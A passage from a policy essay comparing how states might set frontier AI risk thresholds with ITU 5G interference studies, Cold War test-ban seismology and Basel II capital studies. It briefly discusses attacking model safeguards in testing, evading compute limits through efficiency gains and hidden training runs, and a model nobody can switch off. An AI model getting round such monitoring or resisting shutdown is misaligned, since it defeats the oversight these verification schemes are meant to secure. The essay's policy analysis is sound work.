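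If a body with universal membership had to decide by consensus, a single government could block a threshold. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes this a real possibility. A large meeting could also drift towards subjects that more states care about, such as access to AI. That would be reasonable for most members, but the study would not get done.

Two small groups might also form instead of one. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group focused on chip and AI supply chains, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. Neither group produces studies of tolerable risk, but if each began to write its own testing standards, states could end up with two sets of baseline assumptions and no common figure to negotiate over.

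The ITU avoids some of this difficulty by opening its studies to everyone while relying on the members who take part. Fewer than half of its member states attended the meeting that assigned the studies for the current cycle, but the others could still read the documents and object later. For AI, the institutes and the two powers could agree on a protocol, run the tests, publish everything that would not help an attacker, and let other states question the assumptions before any negotiation. The UN panel could review the methods, which would not require access to the models.

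A small group of states has a much weaker claim to set the tolerable risk than to carry out the measurements. Two governments that can measure how well a model breaks into a hospital's network still cannot decide for other states how many hospitals it is acceptable to lose to such attacks. The Global Dialogue is the only existing AI forum where all these states could discuss that figure, and they would have to extend its mandate beyond May 2027 to do so.

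## Have rival states prepared a threshold this way before?

If the United States and China prepared an AI threshold together, each would suspect the other of seeking a military advantage. The 5G studies faced much less distrust. Negotiators on a nuclear test ban faced at least as much, and between 1958 and 1996 they repeatedly asked seismologists from both sides of the Cold War to work out which nuclear tests could be detected. Bank supervisors set limits using figures supplied by the banks they regulate, a problem that would also arise with AI thresholds.

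### A detection network for a test ban

By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted a monitoring system before they signed anything, while the Soviets wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study monitoring, and told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), Richards and Zavales explain that the Soviets took this to mean the talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought the talks would show whether a treaty was feasible.

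Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect nuclear tests in the air and the oceans, which produce sound waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test is detectable only through seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted one way to tell the two apart, based on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake makes it first move down at some stations. Background noise hides this first movement when the event is small, so the number of stations determined the smallest explosion that a network could identify.

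The delegations proposed networks of very different sizes:

| Proposal | Network | What it would identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 posts, with existing earthquake stations for underground tests | By Western estimates, existing stations could identify 90% of events of 20 kilotons or more, and 50% of those of 5 kilotons or more |
| British | 160–170 posts with about ten seismometers each | 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |
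| American | About 650 stations | 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |

A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. The conference recommended a network based on the British proposal, with 170 to 180 posts according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Each year the network would leave some events of about 5 kilotons unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The Soviets estimated 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

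The experts had thus agreed on how small an explosion a network of a given size could identify, much as an ITU study relates a limit to its assumptions. They did not decide who would order an inspection. The West wanted inspectors to visit every unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case and each member to have a veto. The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton US test called Rainier.

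### New tests and a very large hole

The United States carried out more underground tests that October in the Hardtack II series. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviets that explosions seemed to produce weaker seismic waves than Rainier had suggested. Many more earthquakes would then look like a 5-kiloton explosion, and the agreed network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton test, compared with the 20 to 100 estimated in Geneva.

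At about the same time, physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavity. The surrounding rock would flex and spring back, and much less of the energy would turn into seismic waves. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one. A US government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the physicist Robert Bacher told officials that the method needed a hole of about a million cubic metres. A sphere of that volume would be about 125 metres across.

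The Soviets asked why a country that was serious about a ban would pay people to find ways around it. Their suspicion was understandable, since some of the theory's supporters did oppose a ban. But a state that relies on a limit has to know how others could evade it. A rival government could easily have the same suspicion of people who test AI safeguards by trying to defeat them.

According to the State Department, the US presidential adviser George Kistiakowsky traced the new pessimism to the assumptions that muffling by a factor of ten would work and that inspectors would rarely find anything. Without those assumptions, and with the better instruments Berkner's panel had recommended, the outlook was much the same as in 1958. This was in effect a sensitivity analysis, but only the United States had done it.

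### How the 1959 talks broke down

In November 1959 the Soviets agreed to discuss the new data, and Soviet, American and British seismologists and physicists met as Technical Working Group 2. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) reconstructs the arguments from the verbatim records.

The Soviet delegation objected first to the instruments. American stations had used a seismograph that differed slightly from the 1958 specification, and the Soviets said this made the data irrelevant. The Americans replied that no existing seismograph, including the Soviet ones, met the specification. The delegations then argued over which readings to use. Between roughly 1,100 and 2,500 km from an explosion, the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves, and the Soviets left out stations in this "shadow zone". The Americans insisted on using every reading.

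These choices led to different formulas for the seismic magnitude (M) of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

| | American | Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The formulas nearly agree for large explosions and differ most for the small ones that were hardest to police. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, like the decibel, so a gap of about half a unit changed the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions by a factor of eight.

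Later research supports neither side. A formula that seismologists published in 1981 for the Nevada test site gives a 1-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.9, about midway between the two sides' figures. By Richards and Zavales's earthquake counts, roughly 9,000 earthquakes a year are stronger than that, close to the 10,000 that the 1958 conference had assumed. The conference's experts were partly lucky, because they had so little data, but their joint estimate was much closer to the later figure than either of the national estimates that replaced it.

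Every scientist's technical position matched their nationality, even though the Americans disagreed about whether a ban was desirable. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, and Latter, who opposed one, both defended the muffling theory. Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to disagree. But Washington had sent its scientists to update the 1958 estimates, while Moscow had instructed its scientists not to accept any change to them.

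The Soviet, British and American delegations could not agree on a joint statement. Their report had one annex of agreed improvements and three that gave each delegation's separate views. Unlike readers of the 5G studies, the test ban diplomats had no common baseline for comparing the three positions.

### A threshold without agreed science

Two months later, on 11 February 1960, the United States proposed a threshold anyway. It offered to ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, as well as underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted the number on 19 March, about three months after the two governments' experts had failed to agree on the science behind it. Its condition was that both sides also suspend smaller tests.

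It probably helped that stations can measure magnitude fairly directly, whereas analysts have to infer an explosion's yield. But the same magnitude can correspond to different yields at different sites. American experts thought 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Later measurements showed that it corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock transmits seismic waves better. The same magnitude threshold would therefore have limited Soviet tests there to about a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada. Scores on an agreed AI test could mislead negotiators in the same way if they overstated what one country's models can do and understated what another's can.

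The two sides agreed on the number but did not reach a treaty, because they still disagreed about inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. Some of the new evidence was awkward for both sides. In December 1961 the United States exploded 3 kilotons in New Mexico salt, and the seismic signal was stronger than that of an earlier 5-kiloton test in Nevada, which was encouraging for detection. But analysts estimated the explosion's depth at 130 km when it was about 350 metres, so it would have counted as an earthquake under the inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed.

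More encouragingly, American seismologists found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 each year, rather than the 100 they had assumed. By early 1963 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. Better evidence had helped to narrow the gap from seventeen inspections to between five and eight. Seismology could not settle the remaining difference, because the Soviets regarded inspections as a cover for spying and President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a comprehensive ban.

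The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 therefore left out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, and set up no monitoring system. Khrushchev had rejected a similar offer from Eisenhower in 1959, although tests in the atmosphere and the oceans were already easier to monitor than underground ones. By 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had made both governments keener to reach some agreement.

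The superpowers and four other countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The American pessimism about monitoring also proved excessive. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in Geneva.

### Twenty years of joint trials

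The next attempt was slower and more successful. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that after another short meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a concrete result. Sweden proposed a standing group, and in July 1976 the international disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system". Dahlman later chaired the group and describes its work in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013).

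By 1978 the GSE had an outline design with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and shared centres to analyse it. Members then tested the design in three large trials:

| Trial | Countries | Seismic stations | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 37 | 75 | 3 |
| 1991 | 34 | 60 | 4 |
| 1995–2000 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | 1 |

The 1991 trial shows how a rehearsal can reveal weaknesses in a system. Stations sent data for 42 days to centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that all four centres had found only about 40% of the events on the final list. Analysts could not match more than half of the reported signals to any event. About half of the participating stations were in or near Europe. The GSE then replaced the four centres with one and divided the network into primary stations, which sent data continuously,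 and auxiliary stations, which sent it on request.

The GSE avoided much of what had gone wrong in 1959. Its trials mostly recorded natural earthquakes, so no government could be accused of arranging the evidence. Members met for four weeks every year and had only two chairs in two decades, so they had time to repeat a test that went badly. They also postponed the most contentious question, how to identify the source of a seismic event, which had divided the experts in 1959. In 1991 the GSE noted that it had not yet addressed this question. It concentrated on producing a common record that each government could use to judge whether another had broken a ban.

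The GSE's work did not create the political will for a treaty. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), by a British non-profit that works on treaty verification, credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one. States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996, long after the GSE had outlined a monitoring system, and by then they had a prototype to use. The group's third trial was running during the negotiations, and NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismological institute, reported in May 1996 that the trial's first year supported a network of about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations.

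The treaty has 187 signatories but is still not in force, because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its monitoring system still works, with more than 300 stations of several kinds, according to NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Like the GSE's early trials, the joint tests that AI safety institutes have run so far taught members more about their methods than about what they were measuring. The institutes will have less time to learn than the GSE did, because AI models become more capable between trials. Evidence of a model's abilities also does not cross borders as seismic waves do.

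### Bank capital and the banks' own figures

Money can distort technical preparation as well. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members in the mid-2000s came from 13 countries, sets minimum standards for bank capital, the funds that absorb a bank's losses. More capital makes a bank safer but usually reduces its profits. Under the Committee's first set of rules, a bank multiplied each loan by a fixed risk weight and held capital equal to at least 8% of the total. The second set, Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default and how much the bank would then lose. A bank with lower estimates would need less capital.

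The Basel Committee tested its proposals with quantitative impact studies, in which banks worked out what the proposed rules would require of them. For the fifth study, supervisors gave banks protected copies of a common workbook so that the results could be combined. The analysis covered 382 banks in 32 countries, according to the Committee's *QIS 5*.

The fourth study had already caused alarm in the United States. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reports that required capital fell by 15.5% across 26 American institutions, and by more than 26% at half of them. Requirements fell by 74% for home equity loans and rose by 66% for credit cards. Average risk weights for loans to companies, banks and governments also varied widely among banks, from 21% to 54% in the middle half of the group, or about $1.70 to $4.30 of capital for every $100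 lent.

The agencies found that differences in the banks' data and methods mattered more than differences in their portfolios, though some banks do lend to safer customers. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, told Congress in 2005 that capital requirements had differed greatly for what appeared to be identical risks, and that all the agencies considered the results unacceptable.

The common workbook had standardised the calculation but left each bank to choose its own inputs. Supervisors did not check the returns, and many banks admitted that their systems were unfinished. The economy was also healthy, so recent defaults were low, which probably made future defaults look less likely than they were. The agencies could not tell whether the study had overstated or understated the final requirements, and the Federal Reserve does not accuse banks of deliberately choosing low estimates. But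 banks had a clear incentive to do so. In the fifth study, large banks that tried both the standard approach and the simpler of the two approaches based on their own estimates needed 13.3% less capital under the latter.

An AI study would have the same weakness if every developer ran the same agreed test but chose its own elicitation settings and estimated how well its own safeguards worked.

The studies still influenced the rules. US regulators announced revised plans in September 2005, and *Basel Committee postpones release of QIS5 data to June*, a trade press report, links a year's delay to the fall in capital. The regulators also proposed a trigger in case total required capital fell by more than 10%. The Basel Committee was less worried. Its *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) gives an average fall in required capital of 6.8% for large, internationally active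 banks. The Committee could have offset this by raising a multiplier in the formula from 1.06 to at least 1.14. It left the multiplier unchanged, saying that the good economy had affected the results by an amount it could not measure and that the data were still uncertain.

That uncertainty could equally have justified a higher multiplier until better data arrived. American regulators and the rest of the Committee had similar evidence but differed over how much risk to accept in the meantime. They could tolerate the difference because each country writes the Basel standards into its own rules and can add safeguards.

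The American trigger may be the most useful part of this case for AI. States could agree to review a threshold if severe incidents exceeded the number their study had forecast. This would let them adopt a limit before they were sure of the inputs. They would need to decide beforehand how to count incidents and what would happen if the count exceeded the forecast. GAO similarly asked US bank regulators to clarify how they would calculate a fall in capital and what they would do if it exceeded 10%.

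## Where does the comparison with spectrum fail?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD and UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summary of their workshop on thresholds, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". It warns against copying the numerical limits used in nuclear power and aviation, partly because frontier models have no single purpose.

Engineers can list the services a base station might disturb because it does one job in one band, but nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose model. An AI study could take one danger at a time, much as ITU studies look at particular pairs of services, but a developer releases the whole model at once. If a government found a model safe for biology but unsafe for hacking, it would have to rely on safeguards to block the hacking while leaving the biology available.

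### A lead may be worth more than the rules

Two neighbours that transmit on the same frequency spoil each other's signals, so each gains by following a common plan as long as the other does. AI may reward the state that refuses. Suppose that crossing a threshold gives a state an advantage worth B, but adds a probability p of a disaster that would cost it D. The state gains by crossing whenever

B > p × D

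even if the disaster would cost its neighbours far more. If it expects its rival to cross anyway, it has even less reason to hold back, because it would bear much of the risk without the advantage.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that wanting to train frontier models at home can make a country less willing to accept outside safety limits. American policy partly fits this. According to Berkowitz, President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in AI is beating China. A week after the September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress*, 2026), although the summit had produced a dialogue and an incident channel.

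Radio users also do not always have a mutual incentive to prevent interference. Weather sensors transmit nothing, so a 5G operator whose leakage spoils their data suffers no interference in return. The United States still accepted a limit much stricter than its own. But that limit required only better filters and some lost performance, which is minor compared with the possible shift in military power at stake in frontier AI.

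*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to work on AI that would far surpass humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But they argue that if leaders believed superintelligence had even a 10% chance of killing everyone, no advantage would justify the risk. This reasoning holds if leaders accept the 10%, but Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. A study could change a government's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but not how much it values being ahead.

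States could also offer each other incentives to take part. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that only countries with approved safety rules should be able to import advanced chips. Stauffacher wants to pair limits with help in using AI, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Either incentive might attract most countries, but it would do less for the United States, which already has the technology, or for China, which is building its own chip industry.

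States' willingness to accept a threshold depends partly on what it restricts. A limit on the models that states may build would require them to give up the whole advantage. A limit on the models that companies may release to the public would require much less, because a government could still keep a dangerous capability for its own use. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains when criminals have the best hacking tools. Incentives could therefore prevent agreement on a limit on building models, but a limit on release has a reasonable chance. A release limit would still leave a large gap, because it would not protect anyone from governments or from a model that causes harm before release.

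### From a test score to a victim

Engineers have used decades of measurements to check their models of how radio signals weaken, but AI has no accepted model of the steps between a test score and actual harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes evaluations as an immature science and cites AISI's view that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

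For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But according to Quinn, a technology journalist, AISI could not determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

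Real-world use did not settle how much the model had added either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so spending may explain the rise as much as the model's skill does. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

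However, tested physics left much of the 5G dispute unsettled. Members agreed on how signals travel but still produced limits 25 dB apart. The studies were useful partly because they showed how much each assumption mattered. An AI study could also show this, even with a much poorer model of harm.

Even a poor model of risk may be good enough to clear some AI systems. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a system that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Radio studies work similarly, in that ITU members usually keep arguing only when a cautious study finds a conflict. States could likewise agree on a score below which they would leave AI systems alone, and argue only about those above it. Testers would first have to bring out each system's full ability, since a badly run test also produces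 a low score.

Because the science is missing, a study probably can't derive a single limit, such as NASA and NOAA's −51.2 dBW for base stations, but it could still report ranges and their causes.

### Learning from harm that has not happened

Interference is common, and engineers can usually measure it. Severe AI incidents are rare, and the worst ones have never happened. The invented cyberattack example allowed 0.1 extra severe incidents a year. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the rate was no higher, states would need about 30 years without a single one, since the chance of seeing none at that rate is

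e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 5%

In practice it would take longer, because investigators would also have to decide which attacks would have happened without AI. A review trigger like the one American bank regulators proposed would be slow for the same reason. If the true rate were double the agreed one, the chance of no incident in five years would still be 37%.

Radio negotiators also sometimes act without evidence. They adopted the satellite limits of 2000 before anyone had built the constellations those limits covered, and weather forecasters cannot detect the interference that harms them most. Evidence of AI-enabled cyberattacks is also growing. In the newsletter post *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed such attacks largely as hypothetical in 2025, but by 2026 described real ones, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

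States could learn faster by counting smaller incidents. Suppose 100 minor AI-assisted break-ins occur for every severe one. At the agreed rate, there would then be ten minor break-ins a year, and at double that rate there would be twenty. States could usually detect the difference with one or two years of data. But the ratio of 100 is also an assumption, and it could change if better models make it easier to turn a minor break-in into a severe one.

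The harm a mistake could do is a harder problem. If a 5G limit is too loose, forecasters lose data until states tighten it. An engineered epidemic, or a model that nobody can switch off, might leave no second chance, so states cannot wait for incidents to correct the threshold. A precise number would also imply knowledge that nobody has. The lack of evidence therefore rules out a numerical criterion for pathogens and loss of control, at least for now. For cyberattacks, it is a reason to set up good incident reporting before setting one.

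### What inspectors could see

A regulator with the right antenna can measure a transmitter from a distance without the owner's permission, but measuring a model's abilities requires running it. Most treaty proposals therefore regulate computation instead. Belfield argues that frontier training is easy to find because it needs huge, expensive sites and a steady supply of specialized chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

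The draft by Scher and colleagues, which takes this approach, prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing models. Governments would locate chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.

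| Question | Could compute limits and chip tracking answer it? |
|---|---|
| Where are the large clusters of AI chips? | Mostly, if intelligence agencies and inspectors find the older chips as well as the new ones |
| Are the chips training a new model or running an old one? | Probably, with inspectors on site |
| How much computation did a training run use? | Roughly, in monitored facilities |
| Has a developer found a more efficient method? | No, this takes interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
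| What can the finished model do? | No, someone has to test it |
| Do its safeguards work? | No, someone has to attack them |

The fourth question matters because better methods weaken any fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over four years, the length of an ITU cycle, that is a factor of 81, or 19 dB in radio terms. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would then need about 1.2 × 10^22, and a few months later a developer could train it without telling anyone. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 10^15 useful operations a second, would take around two years to reach 10^24 operations but only about a week to reach 10^22. A single breakthrough could make the limit obsolete sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation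 needed by a factor of about seven.

For this reason the draft also restricts research into better methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough to make interviews and whistleblower schemes practical. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such restrictions are also much more intrusive than anything in the Radio Regulations, and secret research is harder to detect than a hidden data centre.

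Experts also disagree widely about the right level. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed begin oversight at levels from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and Stauffacher suggests 10^26 to 10^27 for a treaty limited to extreme risks. Together these span a factor of a million, or 60 dB, although they differ partly because they attach different duties to the threshold.

The ITU leaves enforcement to national regulators, which usually works because the victims of interference notice it and complain. A secret AI project might have no such victims until it was too late to prevent the harm.

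A model on sale is closer to a transmitter on the air, because anyone who can buy access can test it and attack its safeguards. Rival institutes could check each other's results this way if developers sold access in both countries, but they could not test the version without safeguards. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview shows that a government can also examine a restricted model, though probably not a rival's. Chip tracking could therefore support a limit on training, and outside tests could support a limit on release, but neither could prove that a rival had no dangerous model in a private laboratory.

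### Four-year cycles and seven-month jumps

AI changes too fast for the ITU's four-year cycle, let alone the twelve years that the 24 GHz limits will have taken. One measure of AI progress is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026. At the newer rate, an improvement that once took a full ITU cycle would take less than seven months.

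There are good reasons not to read this as a sevenfold acceleration in ability. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed progress then arrived all at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most progress in that period came from later stages of training. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news article, reports a METR note of 5 December on why two indexes of ability show no matching break.

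But by April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering. Progress therefore seems to have sped up, though probably by much less than a factor of seven, and even the old pace was too fast for a four-year cycle.

Epoch AI's study of Mythos Preview gives a more direct measure for cyberattacks. On tests that mostly involve exploiting known flaws, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A jump of that size would be a nuisance for a one-year study and could make a four-year study useless. Part of the public argument about the model arose because testers had used an early version in their comparisons, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Epoch AI published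 its analysis on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released a successor.

Developers can also get around a limit by improving their models in ways it doesn't measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Under this proposal, each laboratory would stop at agreed levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A limit on loss would encourage developers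 to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The 24 GHz limit is harder to avoid because it caps the total power a station leaks into the sensors' band, however the equipment produces it.

The usual answer to the speed problem is to revise the numbers more often than the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal for annual reviews in Geneva and another for changes as often as every couple of months. The EU's AI Act already leaves revisions of its compute threshold to the AI Office. But experts who could update a study's inputs between conferences would have real power, and a government that distrusted them might insist on approving each change, which would bring back the delay. Still, the speed problem seems to count against the ITU's timetable rather than its way of comparing assumptions.

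### Inputs too dangerous to publish

ITU members can rerun a rival's calculation because they have its inputs. The inputs to an AI study would include the test tasks, the prompts that bring out a model's full ability, and the methods that defeat its safeguards. Publishing them could help an attacker more than the model itself does. It would also spoil the tests, since developers might train later models on the answers, even by accident.

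Commercial secrecy is probably the easier problem. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return. One company's disclosure can evidently prompt another's, at least when the figures wouldn't help criminals.

Inspections create a similar risk, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Engineers may be able to reduce this risk. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

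Institutes could publish a digital fingerprint of the full set of test tasks before testing begins, so that anyone who later saw the tasks could confirm that nobody had changed them to suit the result. They could release the hacking tasks once the software's owners had fixed the flaws and most users had installed the fixes, but they would have to keep the biological tasks secret, because a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous.

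Secrecy therefore affects who can check a study more than whether it can be done. A small country can repeat the calculations in an ITU document, but in an AI study it would have to trust the institutes that had seen the secret tasks, and it might want one of its own experts to take part.

### Which failures matter most

The differences do more damage to a limit on building models than to a limit on releasing them. In order of seriousness:

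| Difference | Limit on building models | Limit on releasing models |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Sink it unless leaders come to fear the technology more than they value a lead | Make agreement harder, but leave a shared interest in keeping tools from criminals |
| Verification | Sinks a limit on ability; a compute limit could work for a few years with inspectors | Outsiders can test what is on sale |
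| Evidence | Sinks a numerical limit for pathogens and loss of control | The same, but cyberattacks leave a record to work from |
| Speed | Requires frequent revision of any compute limit | Requires frequent new tests |
| Science | Allows ranges, not one derived figure | The same |
| Secrecy | Restricts who can check the inspections | Restricts who can check the tests |

Incentives matter more than verification because governments that want a limit can agree to inspections, but better inspections do little to secure a limit that governments do not want. In the test-ban talks, monitoring was good enough decades before states agreed on a comprehensive treaty. But weak incentives and poor verification also make each other worse. A state that might gain from cheating needs closer monitoring, and a state that cannot monitor its rival has more reason to cheat first. Radio rarely has both problems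 at once, which is probably its most important difference from frontier AI.

Spectrum is more like AI in its evidence and science. Radio negotiators have often relied on guesses too, and could do so safely because their mistakes were usually small and reversible. States could rely on guesses more safely for cyberattacks than for pathogens, and more safely for models on a developer's servers than for models anyone can download.

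## How would a first AI compatibility study run?

A first study needs a question narrow enough to answer. Cyberattacks are the most promising subject because they leave evidence, and a suitable question would be what level of hacking ability should require every developer to apply an agreed set of safeguards. Nobody has run such a study. The procedure proposed here keeps the ITU's order of work, adds rules where the radio studies ran into trouble, and would take 44 weeks.

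| Stage | 5G studies for WRC-19 | Proposed AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Came from the previous conference | 4 weeks |
| Agreeing the inputs | 16 months | 12 weeks |
| Studies | 17 months | 12 weeks |
| Report | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| Negotiation, with preparation | 9 months | 12 weeks |
| Total | 48 months | 44 weeks |

The radio timeline starts in December 2015. Cook (2017) gives 31 March 2017 as the deadline for inputs to Task Group 5/1, which Cook chaired, in *WRC-19 agenda item 1.13*. The group's last meeting was in August 2018. According to ITU's *Report of the Conference Preparatory Meeting (CPM) to World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC)* (2019), the preparatory meeting approved the report in February 2019, and the conference ended that November.

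AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete four times out of five doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Two later models improved faster than that trend. If task length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about fourfold during a 44-week study and more than a thousandfold over 48 months.

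The shorter timetable would give a small ministry only a few weeks to read the report, rather than the ITU's five months, and would leave regional groups little time to form common positions. Researchers would not have time to run a new trial with human participants, so they would have to estimate uplift from older ones. With a single subject, negotiators would also be unable to trade concessions on one item for concessions on another.

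### A one-page mandate (4 weeks)

States would first agree on a single page setting out the question, the models the study covers, the dates, the rules for handling deadlock, and a promise to open negotiations once the report is ready. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. A study covering that whole range would probably never finish.

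The main choice is whether to include models that anyone can download. Attackers will turn to them if safeguards on hosted models block them, so leaving them out would miss an obvious risk. But a developer cannot maintain safeguards on a copy that somebody else runs, so including these models would mean negotiating whether to release them at all, which would be much harder. A first study would do better to cover only hosted models and reserve part of the tolerable risk for downloadable ones.

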